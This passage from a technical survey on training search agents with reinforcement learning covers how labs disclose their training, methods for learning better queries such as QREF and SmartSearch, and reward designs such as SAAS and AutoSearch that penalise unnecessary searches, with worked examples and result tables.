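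| BM25 | 35.2 | It made more and more search calls |
| E5, approximate | 37.9 | It made a moderate number |
| E5, exact | 43.0 | It made a moderate number |

With random passages, searching never helped, and the model learned to avoid it even though search calls carried no penalty. With BM25, one search often failed, so the model learned to search again. The model adapted to how useful the search tool was in general, but this doesn't show that it learned to tell which individual questions it could answer without searching.

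A trained model can also use a better search engine than the one it trained with. The version trained with exact E5 scored 42.4 on Bamboogle with that retriever and 56.0 with Google. On a sample of SimpleQA questions, the same switch raised its score from 26.5 to 60.3. Researchers can therefore avoid live web searches during training. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) takes this approach on a larger scale, training on a saved snapshot of the web and switching to live search afterwards.

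The 0-or-1 outcome reward is still the standard baseline. *EG-GRPO* (2026), which credits individual steps according to the evidence they contribute, compares its method with GRPO using that reward on questions that require searching the live web. Newer variants can do better than ordinary GRPO. On 500 questions sampled from four hard test sets, a model trained with the *KnowGPO* (2026) method solved 230, while one trained with GRPO solved 192.

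### What laboratories disclose

Several companies offer research agents, which search the web for minutes at a time and write a report. The companies confirm in their own documents that they train these agents by reinforcement learning, but some give much more detail than others.

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes an early version of its o3 model that learned to search, click, scroll and interpret files through reinforcement learning on browsing tasks. Some tasks had known answers, and others were open-ended and came with a rubric listing criteria for a good response. Another model graded the responses against the answers or rubrics. Exact match wouldn't work for open-ended tasks, because good reports differ in wording. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research*, the methods were the same as for o1, the company's first reasoning model. The system card's section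 on training doesn't specify the algorithm, the number of tasks, the search engine or any penalty for searching.

Moonshot AI trained *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) mainly with REINFORCE, using an outcome reward and a discount that favors shorter successful rollouts. During training, the agent's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, rose from 8.6% to 26.9%, and Moonshot AI credits almost all of the gain to reinforcement learning. The agent takes an average of 23 reasoning steps per task. Moonshot AI designed some of the training tasks to be impossible or much harder without a particular tool. Such tasks are good for teaching a model to use tools, but they give it little practice in recognizing when it doesn't need one.

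*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) documents the algorithm most fully. DeepSeek trained a specialist search model by large-scale reinforcement learning, used it to generate examples for the general model, and then trained the general model further with GRPO. The reward for agent tasks combines a rule-based outcome score with penalties for length and for mixing languages. DeepSeek computes the advantage by subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so the four Versus rollouts would get +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. All post-training, including this work, used more than 10% as much computation as pre-training.

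Unlike Search-R1, the systems in these reports often go through another training stage before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek uses a "cold-start" phase to teach its model to combine reasoning with tool use. *REDSearcher* (2026) first fine-tunes its model on synthetic example searches, leaving out those with many failed tool calls. *QUEST* (2026), an open project from Ohio State University, also fine-tunes on examples first. Training on example searches has therefore returned, though models now generate the examples instead of people. The failure of the reasoning model in Jin and colleagues' study suggests that these examples may help by giving reinforcement learning some successful searches to start from.

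Longer tasks make it harder to assign credit. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) uses PPO rather than simpler algorithms because PPO's critic gives feedback on individual tokens in rollouts that involve many tools. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), one agent delegates parts of a task to others working in parallel. Moonshot AI trains only the delegating agent and leaves the others' rollouts out of the objective. As with masking retrieved passages, the trained model learns only from what it wrote itself.

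Google has published much less. *Build with Gemini Deep Research* (Haas and Basu Mallick, 2025) attributes the agent's ability to "scaling multi-step reinforcement learning for search" but doesn't give the algorithm, the reward or the data. Google's product page, *Deep Research*, lists skills that the company trained Gemini to have, such as breaking a problem into smaller tasks. Google had released two newer agents by April 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

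Developers sometimes release a model's weights without disclosing how they trained it. Anyone can download Kimi K2 Thinking, which can search the web, but DeepLearning.AI's article *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques* lists its specific training methods and datasets as undisclosed. Outsiders can count how often such a model searches, but they can't trace that behavior to a particular reward.

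## Learning what to type into the search box

A correct decision to search doesn't help if the query returns the wrong passages. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu and Zhu (2026) measured how much this matters by giving six agents the same 830 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a test of hard-to-find facts with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. All six agents used the same embedding retriever, which returned five results per search. Human annotators had marked the documents that contain enough information to work out each answer.

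All six agents searched many times per question, so whether they searched can't explain the differences between them. GLM 5.1 found 78.7% of the marked documents with a median of 14 searches per question, while gpt-oss-120b found only 52.0% with 33. On the 366 questions where only some agents found a marked document, those that found one answered 73.8% correctly, and the others 2.2%. Part of the gap may come from knowledge rather than skill at wording queries, since an agent that can already guess the answer can search for it by name.

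### One question, five kinds of query

*Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022) discusses the question "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" The German company Mack Rides built Lost Gravity, a roller coaster in a Dutch amusement park. The table shows what each method might send to the retriever.

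| Method | First query | Next query |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the question | In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured? | – |
| Rewriting | Lost Gravity roller coaster manufacturer country | – |
| Self-ask | Who manufactured Lost Gravity? | What country is Mack Rides from? |
| IRCoT | In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured? | Lost Gravity was manufactured by Mack Rides. |
| Training on a reward | Lost Gravity roller coaster manufacturer | Mack Rides headquarters |

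FLARE would search with a draft of the next sentence instead.

Copying the question fails here because the Wikipedia article on Lost Gravity doesn't mention where it was made, and an article on Mack Rides shares almost no words with the question. *Query Rewriting for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Ma, Gong and colleagues, 2023) showed that copying can be worse than not searching. ChatGPT scored 32.4 on HotpotQA without searching, but 30.5 when the program sent each question to Bing unchanged. It scored 32.8 when it first rewrote the questions as search queries, and 34.4 when a small model trained for the task rewrote them.

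Small changes in wording can decide whether a search works. In one example from Ma and colleagues, the question was which 2000 movie features the song "All Star". The query *movie "All Star" 2000* failed, but *2000 movie "All Star" song* found the answer. Commercial chat agents also rewrite what users type. According to *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), nearly 80% of user prompts had more than 20 words, while almost all of the agents' queries had fewer than 10 to 15. People's own search queries typically have two to four words.

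Rewriting happens before the first search, so it can't supply the name Mack Rides unless the rewriting model learned it in training. Self-ask, which Press and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids this limit by prompting the model to split the question into sub-questions and answering each with a Google search. The model can then use the answer to one sub-question when it writes the next. Jiang and colleagues found that this kind of decomposition clearly outperformed a single retrieval on 2WikiMultihopQA.

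IRCoT, by Trivedi and colleagues, doesn't need explicit sub-questions, because it uses the model's reasoning as the query:

1. The program searches with the user's question.
2. The model reads the passages and writes one sentence of reasoning.
3. The program searches with that sentence and adds the new passages to the ones it already has.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model writes "answer is" or has written eight sentences.
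5. The model answers the question again from the collected passages, of which there are at most 15.

The sentence "Lost Gravity was manufactured by Mack Rides" is a good query because it names the company to look up next. Not every sentence the model writes does this, as the Kurram Garhi example showed. IRCoT also searches when nothing is left to find. If the model next writes "Mack Rides is a company from Germany", the program searches with that sentence too.

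With GPT-3 and BM25, IRCoT found 11 to 23 percentage points more of the needed passages than a single search using the question. Answer F1 rose by 13.2 points on 2WikiMultihopQA and by 7.1 on both HotpotQA and MuSiQue. On IIRC, retrieval improved by 21 points but the answers didn't improve, probably because GPT-3 already knew many of the facts. The searches for 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue covered only the passages supplied with the test sets, which is easier than searching all of Wikipedia.

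### Giving credit to the right query

None of the prompted methods learns from a failed query. Reinforcement learning can, but if the reward depends only on the final answer, a wrong answer can also make the good queries before it less likely. For example, a model might find out that Mack Rides is German and still answer "the Netherlands" because the roller coaster is there.

These errors tend to cancel out over many attempts, because good queries lead to right answers more often than bad ones. But detecting a small difference between queries takes many attempts, especially when each attempt contains dozens of queries.

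A more direct approach is to reward a query for what it retrieves. This requires knowing which evidence the question needs. Some multi-hop test sets come with their supporting passages marked. If $E$ is the set of marked passages and $C_k$ the part of it that the model has found after $k$ queries, a simple reward for query $k$ is

$$r_k=\frac{|C_k|-|C_{k-1}|}{|E|}$$

Lost Gravity needs two passages, one about the ride and one about its maker. For an attempt with three queries and the wrong answer, the rewards would be:

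| Query | New evidence | $r_k$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lost Gravity roller coaster manufacturer | Passage on the ride | 0.5 |
| Mack Rides headquarters | Passage on the company | 0.5 |
| Mack Rides head office | None | 0 |

Both useful queries now get credit even though the answer was wrong, and the repeated query gets none. *DeepRetrieval* (2025) trains a model to rewrite queries using similar rewards, such as the share of relevant documents the new query finds.

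Where nobody has marked the evidence, a program can check whether the retrieved text contains the reference answer. Ma and colleagues trained their rewriter with PPO on

$$R=\text{EM}+\lambda_fF_1+\lambda_h\,\text{Hit}$$

where EM is exact match, Hit is 1 if the answer appears in the retrieved text and −1 if it doesn't, and $\lambda_f$ and $\lambda_h$ are weights. On a clarified version of Natural Questions, the trained rewriter raised the share of searches that found the answer from 76.4% to 82.2%, but exact match only from 45.8 to 47.8. Hit suits their system, which searches only once. In a longer search it would penalize the first query about Lost Gravity, because the passage that names Mack Rides doesn't mention Germany.

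The evidence that such rewards help is mixed. Jin and colleagues found no consistent gain from an extra reward for retrieving a passage that contains the answer. Wen, Dong and Dou (2026), in *SmartSearch*, had more success with a stricter definition of a good query. The query must not return too many documents that earlier searches already found, and a small model must judge that the search was necessary and that the results contain what the query asked for. Apart from a format reward, an attempt then earns

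$$r=\begin{cases}\max(1-\gamma\,n_{\text{bad}},\,\phi_{\min})&\text{if the answer is right}\\ \min(\gamma\,n_{\text{good}},\,\phi_{\max})&\text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

Here $n_{\text{good}}$ and $n_{\text{bad}}$ count the good and bad queries, $\gamma$ sets the weight of each query, and $\phi_{\min}$ and $\phi_{\max}$ limit their total effect. With $\gamma=0.1$, the attempt in the table would earn 0.2, or 0.9 if its answer had been right. The reward is still one number for the whole attempt, so the repeated query in a failed attempt gets the same credit as the two useful ones.

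SmartSearch averaged 37.5 on four multi-hop sets with a 3-billion-parameter model, against 24.5 for Search-R1, but most of that lead comes from its earlier training stages. In the final stage, ordinary GRPO reached 34.8, and adding the query reward raised this to 35.8. Reaching 37.5 also required a second technique, in which a model rewrites bad queries during training and the search agent continues from the rewritten query. Query scores were at least as useful for choosing examples to imitate. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned only on correct attempts in which every query was good, the average rose from 28.7 to 31.7, with 60% of the data.

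### QREF: a separate model for queries

In SmartSearch, the agent itself has to learn to write better queries. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *QREF*, leave the agent unchanged and put a second model between it and the search engine. They started by examining 300 attempts by WebSailor-32B, an open research agent, at BrowseComp, the web-browsing test on which BrowseComp-Plus is based. WebSailor usually sends several queries at once, and GPT-4.1 looked for three faults in each of 1,992 batches:

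- The queries leave out a detail that the agent has already worked out.
- They are too vague, as "roller coaster company country" would be for Lost Gravity.
- They ask for the same thing in slightly different words.

Each fault occurred in more than 20% of batches, and 47% of batches had at least one. WebSailor answered correctly in 11 of the 41 attempts without a faulty batch, but in only 16 of the 259 with at least one. Hard questions probably account for part of this difference, because they lead to longer attempts with more chances for a fault.

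QREF's refiner is a version of Qwen3-8B. It reads the user's question, the agent's latest reasoning and the proposed batch of search queries, then writes a new batch. It can split queries, remove duplicates and add search operators such as quotation marks. A second component, the evidence filter, removes irrelevant results before the agent sees them.

Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned the refiner on batches that GPT-5.2 had rewritten. They then trained it with PPO on about 100,000 queries, using live web searches. Each training step comes with a list of entities, such as names, that the agent needs to find at that point. A query finds an entity if at least 30% of its top results, of which there are up to ten, mention it. A batch finds it if any of its queries does. The program runs both the agent's batch and the refined one, and sorts the entities into four groups:

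| Found by the agent's batch | Found by the refined batch | Group | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Recovered | +1.0 |
| Yes | Yes | Preserved | +0.1 |
| Yes | No | Lost | −0.8 |
| No | No | Missed | −0.2 |

The reward is the average weight over all the entities:

$$R_{\text{ret}}=\frac{1.0\,N_{\text{recovered}}+0.1\,N_{\text{preserved}}-0.8\,N_{\text{lost}}-0.2\,N_{\text{missed}}}{N_{\text{recovered}}+N_{\text{preserved}}+N_{\text{lost}}+N_{\text{missed}}}$$

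Suppose the agent needs to find Mack Rides and Walibi Holland, the park where Lost Gravity stands, and its own batch of queries finds only the park. A refined batch that finds both earns $(1.0+0.1)/2=0.55$. One that finds only Mack Rides earns $(1.0-0.8)/2=0.10$, and one that finds only the park earns $(0.1-0.2)/2=-0.05$. The last two each find one entity, but the one that finds what the agent missed earns more, so the reward slightly favors changing the agent's queries over leaving them alone. The reward doesn't depend on the agent's final answer, so good queries aren't penalized for a bad answer.

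Two rules discourage the refiner from producing useless searches. The reward is −1 if its output is empty or the program can't parse it, and also if $R_{\text{ret}}$ is negative and at least half of the refined queries return no results.

Chen and colleagues tested QREF with WebSailor and with Tongyi DeepResearch, a stronger open agent. BrowseComp-ZH is a Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp, and GAIA has multi-step tasks that require tools. The scores are percentages of questions answered correctly on the first attempt:

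| | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | GAIA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **WebSailor alone** | 10.8 | 19.0 | 46.2 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3-8B as refiner, prompted | 10.4 | 19.0 | 42.7 | 12.3 |
| Refiner after fine-tuning | 15.6 | 22.5 | 49.6 | 13.0 |
| Refiner after PPO | 17.6 | 25.3 | 52.1 | 15.2 |
| GPT-5.2 as refiner, prompted | 20.1 | 26.0 | 44.4 | 15.3 |
| **Tongyi DeepResearch alone** | 39.9 | 39.7 | 74.4 | 27.6 |
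| Qwen3-8B as refiner, prompted | 30.7 | 38.4 | 70.7 | 25.5 |
| Refiner after fine-tuning | 44.4 | 48.1 | 74.4 | 28.1 |
| Refiner after PPO | 45.6 | 49.5 | 77.8 | 27.7 |
| GPT-5.2 as refiner, prompted | 46.3 | 51.2 | 79.5 | 27.9 |

PPO improved on fine-tuning in seven of the eight comparisons, though usually by only one to three points. The refiner also helped Tongyi DeepResearch finish sooner, reducing its searches on BrowseComp from 46 to 20 per question. GAIA has only 117 questions, so the differences there could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.2, without any special training, scored higher than the trained refiner in seven of the eight comparisons. Chen and colleagues attribute its lead largely to writing many more queries, which also brought in more irrelevant results.

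Better queries explain only part of the gain over the agents alone, because QREF also filters the results. On BrowseComp, WebSailor scored 12.9 with only the refiner, 13.5 with only the filter and 17.6 with both. One example shows why they work well together. The question describes a football defender who commented ahead of a title match, and asks which club he was assistant coach of in 2018. WebSailor's queries left out the match and mostly returned pages about Bristol City. The refiner added the match, and the search found the right man, Djimi Traoré. But WebSailor still answered "Bristol City" until the filter removed the many irrelevant pages from the results.

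### Choosing how to search

Search-R1 and QREF control the wording of a query, while developers choose the retriever and how many results it returns. Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Program Retrievals*, let the model make those choices too. It writes a short Python program from five operations:

| Operation | What it does |
|---|---|
| Sparse retrieval | Searches by matching words, with BM25 |
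| Dense retrieval | Searches by comparing embeddings |
| Fuse | Merges several ranked lists into one |
| Dedup | Removes duplicate documents |
| Rerank | Has another model reorder the documents by relevance and keep the best |

For the first step of the Lost Gravity question, the model might write:

```python
a = sparse_retrieval("Lost Gravity", top_k=20)
b = dense_retrieval("company that built the Lost Gravity roller coaster", top_k=20)
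print(rerank("Lost Gravity manufacturer", fuse(a, b), top_k=3))
```

Only the text the program prints enters the model's input, so the program can examine 40 results and print three for the model to read. Search-R1 instead adds every result to the input. After reading that Mack Rides built the ride, the model can write another program to look up the company.

Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using GRPO and an exact-match reward. A useful program may need several good choices at once, which a model rarely makes by chance, so they added a procedure called program mutation. It takes the last program from an unsuccessful attempt, keeps its queries, and tries different retrievers, numbers of results and reranking settings. If a variant finds enough evidence, the model continues from its results, and the researchers fine-tune it on the new attempt. If the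 new answer is still wrong, they leave the answer out of the loss but keep the program, so the model still learns from the successful search.

The table gives average exact-match scores on the seven usual question sets:

| | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, dense retrieval | 46.9 | 49.4 |
| Programs with dense retrieval only | 47.3 | 48.5 |
| Programs with dense and sparse retrieval | 47.8 | 49.1 |
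| All five operations | 48.7 | 52.2 |
| All five operations and program mutation | 51.5 | 53.1 |

Neither writing programs nor choosing between two retrievers made much difference by itself. The larger model gained most from the full set of operations, and the smaller one from program mutation. But the full set includes a separate 4-billion-parameter reranking model that Search-R1 didn't have. The ablation doesn't include a system that always merges both kinds of results and reranks them, so it can't separate the benefit of choosing from the benefit of better components.

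The models' behavior suggests that choosing search methods case by case mattered little. Dense retrieval appeared in over 99% of attempts after the first 200 training steps. The 8-billion-parameter model ended up using sparse retrieval and reranking in nearly all attempts too. The smaller model did the same when its training included HotpotQA, even on simple questions from Natural Questions. Through reinforcement learning, the models seem to have learned one good way to search and used it almost everywhere, although the queries and the number of results could still vary.

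Programs have a clearer advantage when a question covers many documents, such as one that asks for the most recent documents of a certain kind. On such questions, the 8-billion-parameter model had an F1 score of 19.1, compared with 13.6 for Search-R1, and needed about half as many search rounds.

### How queries go wrong

A model may build a guess into a query. Lost Gravity is in the Netherlands, so a model may assume that a Dutch company built the ride, search for "Vekoma headquarters", and find an accurate page about the wrong manufacturer. A name in the query that appears in neither the user's question nor any earlier result is a sign of such a guess. The name isn't always a mistake, since a model that correctly recalls Mack Rides as the manufacturer can skip a search. Kim and colleagues' prompt encourages this use of memory. One of its examples searches for the director of *Inception*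 and the birthplace of Christopher Nolan in the same program, which works only if the model can identify Nolan as the director without searching. QREF's prompt tells the refiner not to add facts from memory.

Guesses do the most harm when the agent stops checking them. In one of Liu and Zhu's cases, the clues describe Idaho, and the answer is its state bird. GLM 5.1 misread a clue about a neighboring country, settled on the Indian state of Uttarakhand, interpreted the remaining clues to fit, and answered with a Himalayan bird. Kimi K2.6 checked one American state after another and found the right answer with almost the same number of searches.

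Near-repeats are easier to detect, at least in principle. Liu and Zhu divide the number of words that two consecutive queries share by the number of distinct words across both, and count a score of 0.85 or above as a repeat. gpt-oss-120b, the least accurate agent, repeated itself in 5.0% of cases, and the other five agents did so in 1.5% or fewer. But this measure misses most rewordings. "Lost Gravity manufacturer" and "Lost Gravity maker" share two of four words, so they score 0.5, and changing one word in any query of up to 12 words brings the score below the threshold. Comparing the results catches more repeats, as SmartSearch does when it checks for documents that earlier searches already found. By that kind of measure, waste is common. In Liu and Zhu's logs, 20–29% of searches returned only evidence the agent already had, and another 50–70% returned no evidence.

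A model trained on one search engine may also learn habits that fail on another. For example, QREF's refiner can add quotation marks and site restrictions, which narrow a web search but not a search with an ordinary embedding retriever. *From Search to Decision* (2026) therefore distinguishes between how faithfully a query expresses what the agent needs and how well it works with a particular engine. A developer can detect such habits by sending the logged queries to a second engine and checking whether they find much less evidence or more often return nothing.

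The few available tests of this are encouraging. Ma and colleagues trained their rewriter on passages that BM25 had selected from full web pages. When they used Bing's short extracts instead, the rewriter's queries found the answer 73.4% of the time, compared with 61.1% for the original questions. SmartSearch was trained only on Wikipedia, but with live web search it averaged an F1 score of 23.9 on two sets of web tasks, compared with 15.7 for Search-R1. But the benefit of rewriting depends on the retriever. In *BRIGHT+* (2025), queries rewritten by language models clearly improved the results of BM25 and a weaker embedding retriever but hardly changed those of two stronger ones.

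## Learning to stop: rewards that charge for searches

A well-worded query is still wasted if the model already has the answer. Search-R1's outcome-only reward doesn't penalize such searches. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked how a model's searching changed as it trained on an outcome-only reward. By step 50 it searched on nearly every question. The share of searches it made after finding enough evidence kept rising, to about half.

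The obvious remedy is to penalize searches during training, but a penalty that discourages useless searches can also discourage useful ones.

### Over-search and under-search, step by step

*Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines over-search and under-search for single steps of a rollout, where each step contains some reasoning and possibly a search. A step with a search is over-search if the model could have reached the same answer to that step from its weights and the earlier steps alone. A step without a search is under-search if its answer is wrong. Because the earlier steps include any passages the model has retrieved, over-search covers looking up a fact that the model already knows or has just read.

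They detect the two faults like this:

1. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, divides each rollout into steps.
2. For each step with a search, the program takes the text up to the point where the model decided to search. It adds a sentence that commits the model to answering from its own knowledge, and the model answers without searching.
3. QwQ-32B compares this answer with the one the model reached after searching. If they are equivalent, the step counts as over-search.
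4. For each step without a search, GPT-4o answers the same sub-question. If the model's answer differs, the step counts as under-search.

Wu and colleagues tested two 7-billion-parameter models trained by reinforcement learning, Search-R1 and R1-Searcher, on four multi-hop question sets. Search-R1 could have avoided 27.7% of its search steps, and R1-Searcher could have avoided 20.2%. The under-search rates were 34.0% for Search-R1 and 63% for R1-Searcher.

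Both measures probably overstate the problem. The over-search test checks only whether the model gives the same answer with and without the search. If the search returns nothing useful and both answers are wrong in the same way, the step counts as over-search even though the model needed the information. The under-search test counts every error in a step without a search, including errors that another search might not fix, such as misreading a passage or comparing two dates incorrectly.

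Luo found 27.3% for the same model, but the two figures measure different things, so the 27.7% doesn't confirm Luo's result. Luo counted searches made when the model could already answer the whole question correctly, while Wu and colleagues looked at the answer to each step.

A cruder check compares the number of searches with the number of facts needed to answer the question, which is given for each question in MuSiQue and Bamboogle. Search-R1 made more searches than the number of facts needed on 51.2% of MuSiQue questions and 40.8% of Bamboogle questions. It answered only 17% of those MuSiQue questions correctly, compared with 31% of the ones where the two numbers matched, so many of the extra searches were probably retries after a failed search.

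### Rewarding confident searches

Wu and colleagues suspected that models search badly because they are unsure what they know. They sampled five responses per question from four 3-billion-parameter versions of Search-R1, then grouped the responses by the lowest token probability in their search queries, a measure FLARE applies to a drafted sentence. The more confident group, whose lowest probabilities were higher, was more accurate in 10 of 16 comparisons and tied in the other six. The largest gap was about six points.

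Their remedy, β-GRPO, builds this confidence into the reward:

$$r=\begin{cases}1&\text{if the answer is right and every search token has probability}\ge\beta\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $\beta$ is 0.4. A rollout without a search needs only a correct answer. The rule doesn't count searches, but it penalizes them indirectly, because each query is another chance to fall below the threshold. If each query independently has an 80% chance of clearing it, a rollout with one search passes 80% of the time and a rollout with four passes 41% of the time ($0.8^4$).

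Wu and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 model for another 200 steps with each reward. Average exact match on the seven usual test sets was 30.9 with the ordinary reward and 34.4 with β-GRPO. Under-search fell from 42.0% to 34.7%, but over-search fell only from 21.1% to 19.9%, so the method did little to reduce unnecessary searches.

It also failed when they used it from the start of training, because the model never learned to search effectively. Early in training, a model probably writes queries with low confidence, so many right answers that depended on a search would earn no reward.

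### A price for each search

A more direct method subtracts a fixed amount for every search:

$$R=S-\lambda n$$

Here $S$ is the answer's score, $n$ is the number of searches, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per search, as a fraction of the reward for a right answer. At $\lambda=0.05$, the penalty for twenty searches cancels the reward for one right answer.

With this charge, the four attempts at the question about the founder of Versus no longer fall into two equal pairs:

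| Answer | Searches | Reward | Advantage | Advantage without the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 0.95 | +1.15 | +1 |
| Right | 4 | 0.80 | +0.83 | +1 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0 | −0.88 | −1 |
| Wrong | 2 | −0.10 | −1.10 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.4125 and the standard deviation is 0.467, so the first rollout's advantage is $(0.95-0.4125)/0.467=1.15$. Training now favors the short correct rollout over the long one. The long one still has a positive advantage, so its two wasted searches also become more likely, but by less than before. Among the wrong answers, the guess gets a higher reward than the attempt that searched for evidence.

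Let $p_n$ be the probability of a right answer after $n$ searches. One more search raises the expected reward only if

$$p_{n+1}-p_n>\lambda$$

Luo's measurements of Search-R1's accuracy after zero to four searches give a rough idea of what this means in practice. If every question gets the same number of searches, the expected rewards are as follows, with the accuracy itself in the first row:

| $\lambda$ | No search | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Best number |
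|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.185 | 0.340 | 0.430 | 0.460 | 0.470 | 4 |
| 0.02 | 0.185 | 0.320 | 0.390 | 0.400 | 0.390 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 0.185 | 0.290 | 0.330 | 0.310 | 0.270 | 2 |
| 0.10 | 0.185 | 0.240 | 0.230 | 0.160 | 0.070 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 0.185 | 0.140 | 0.030 | −0.140 | −0.330 | 0 |

When each search subtracts 0.20 from the reward, the best fixed policy is never to search, even though two searches would more than double the number of right answers. A model that decides case by case could still search on questions where the gain exceeds 0.20, but it would first have to learn to identify them.

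Guo and colleagues use a reward of this form for the small controller that decides when to interrupt a reasoning model with a search:

$$R=F_1-\lambda_1n-\lambda_2t$$

where $t$ is the total time spent on retrieval. They lower $\lambda_1$ from 0.5 to 0.1 during training. At first, a search has to raise expected F1 by more than half of the maximum score, so the controller is meant to learn which searches help most before it can afford others. The reasoning model itself doesn't change, which probably makes such a high starting price less risky.

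With a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, this system scored 4.4 F1 points higher than Search-R1 on MuSiQue and made 1.8 searches per question instead of 2.4. It took 14.1 seconds per question, compared with 15.8 for Search-R1. The time saved was modest because the model needed 12.4 seconds even without searching. When Guo and colleagues replaced the uncertainty score with a random one, F1 fell by 8.5 points with the same number of searches, which is good evidence that the timing of searches mattered. They didn't test a controller trained without the penalty for searching, so it is unclear how much the penalty contributed.

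### How a flat charge can backfire

Tang and colleagues tried a fixed penalty on the search agent itself. The agent was less accurate than with the outcome-only reward, and around step 250 training collapsed and the number of searches fell sharply. They conclude that the model had learned to avoid searches whether or not it needed them.

One possible reason is the way GRPO computes advantages. Suppose all four attempts at a hard question are wrong, and they made 0, 1, 2 and 3 searches. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per search, the rewards are $0$, $-\lambda$, $-2\lambda$ and $-3\lambda$. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so $\lambda$ cancels, and the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 for any positive $\lambda$. Even a tiny penalty therefore pushes the model strongly towards giving up without searching on questions it can't yet answer, many of which may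 need more searching. Subtracting the mean without dividing, as DeepSeek does, would keep this effect proportional to $\lambda$.

The same rescaling is useful when all four attempts are right. An outcome-only reward then gives GRPO no training signal, but with a penalty for searches, GRPO reinforces the attempts that used fewer.

A collapse can also sustain itself, because a model that rarely searches has few successful searches to learn from.

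A flat penalty for searching also doesn't adjust for what the model knows, which changes during training. Tang and colleagues found that the share of questions their model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

### SAAS: comparing rollouts with and without search

SAAS therefore measures what the current model can do before it charges for anything. For each training question, the model makes one group of attempts with search disabled and another with search available. Let $n_d$ and $n_e$ be the numbers of right answers in the two groups. The program sorts the question into one of three classes:

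- **No search needed** if $n_d$ is at least 2. Every search costs $\alpha$.
- **Search needed** if $n_d=0$ and $n_e>0$. The program finds the smallest number of searches in any correct attempt, and charges $\alpha$ only for searches beyond that number.
- **Undetermined** otherwise. Searches are free.

The charge applies only to fully correct answers, so a wrong attempt never loses reward for having searched. With $\alpha=0.05$, an invented value, the Versus rollouts would earn:

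| Answer | Searches | Flat charge | SAAS, no search needed | SAAS, search needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Right | 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | 2 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |

SAAS trains the model in two stages. The model first learns from answer scores alone, and a penalty for searching is added once its validation score stops improving. Guo and colleagues instead start with a high penalty and lower it, but they train only a controller. SAAS trains the whole model, which has to learn to use search results before it can sensibly learn to search less.

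Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, tested them on the seven usual test sets, and used GPT-4 to grade the answers. HiPRAG, a competing method, penalizes individual search steps that it classifies as unnecessary.

| | 3 billion: accuracy | Searches | 7 billion: accuracy | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 41.2 | 1.47 | 42.9 | 1.25 |
| HiPRAG | 43.6 | 1.89 | 49.8 | 2.19 |
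| SAAS | 45.8 | 1.13 | 48.7 | 0.97 |

The larger SAAS model made fewer than half as many searches as HiPRAG, but its accuracy was 1.1 points lower. Most of that gap comes from Natural Questions, where SAAS scored 47.8 and HiPRAG 56.0.

Delaying the penalty for searches and repeatedly measuring what the model knows both seem to matter. When the penalty applied from the start, the smaller model made 0.95 searches per question, but its accuracy fell to 40.9. When Tang and colleagues classified the questions only once, using the untrained model, accuracy was 42.8 with 1.07 searches per question.

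SAAS is one of the few methods here that learn to answer some questions without searching. Its 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.56 searches per question on TriviaQA and 1.30 on MuSiQue. It still searched on 45.9% of the questions it could answer without searching, compared with 82.8% for Search-R1.

A lucky guess can also distort the penalty. If the model happens to answer correctly without searching in one attempt where search is available, the smallest number of searches in a successful attempt is zero, so every search on that question lowers the reward by $\alpha$.

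### AutoSearch: rewarding sufficiency and efficiency separately

SAAS gives one reward to the whole attempt, whereas in *AutoSearch*, Sun, Chong and colleagues (2026) reward individual searches. They first made a 14-billion-parameter model search a fixed number of times. With one search, the model nearly reached its best score on Natural Questions, but its accuracy on Bamboogle rose until the third search and then fell. The best number of searches also depended on the model's size.

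During training, AutoSearch looks for the point at which each attempt had enough evidence. After every search, the model writes an intermediate answer from what it has read so far. Let $t_c$ be the number of searches after which this answer first matches the reference. Ignoring a small constant, the efficiency reward for each search is then:

- $0.4/t_c-0.05$ for every search up to $t_c$
- −0.1 for every later search
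- 0.025 for every search if no intermediate answer is right

The $t_c$ useful searches earn a total of $t_c(0.4/t_c-0.05)=0.4-0.05\,t_c$. In effect, the model receives 0.4 for finding enough evidence, then loses 0.05 for each search it needed and 0.1 for each one it didn't. In the Versus rollout with four searches, the first two earn 0.15 each and the two confirming ones lose 0.1 each, for a total of 0.10. Stopping after the second search would have earned 0.30. A failed attempt earns a small reward for each search, which weakens the incentive to give up on hard questions.

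The model gets a separate quality reward for any increase in the F1 score of its intermediate answer over the best earlier score. It also gets rewards for a correct final answer and for following the format.

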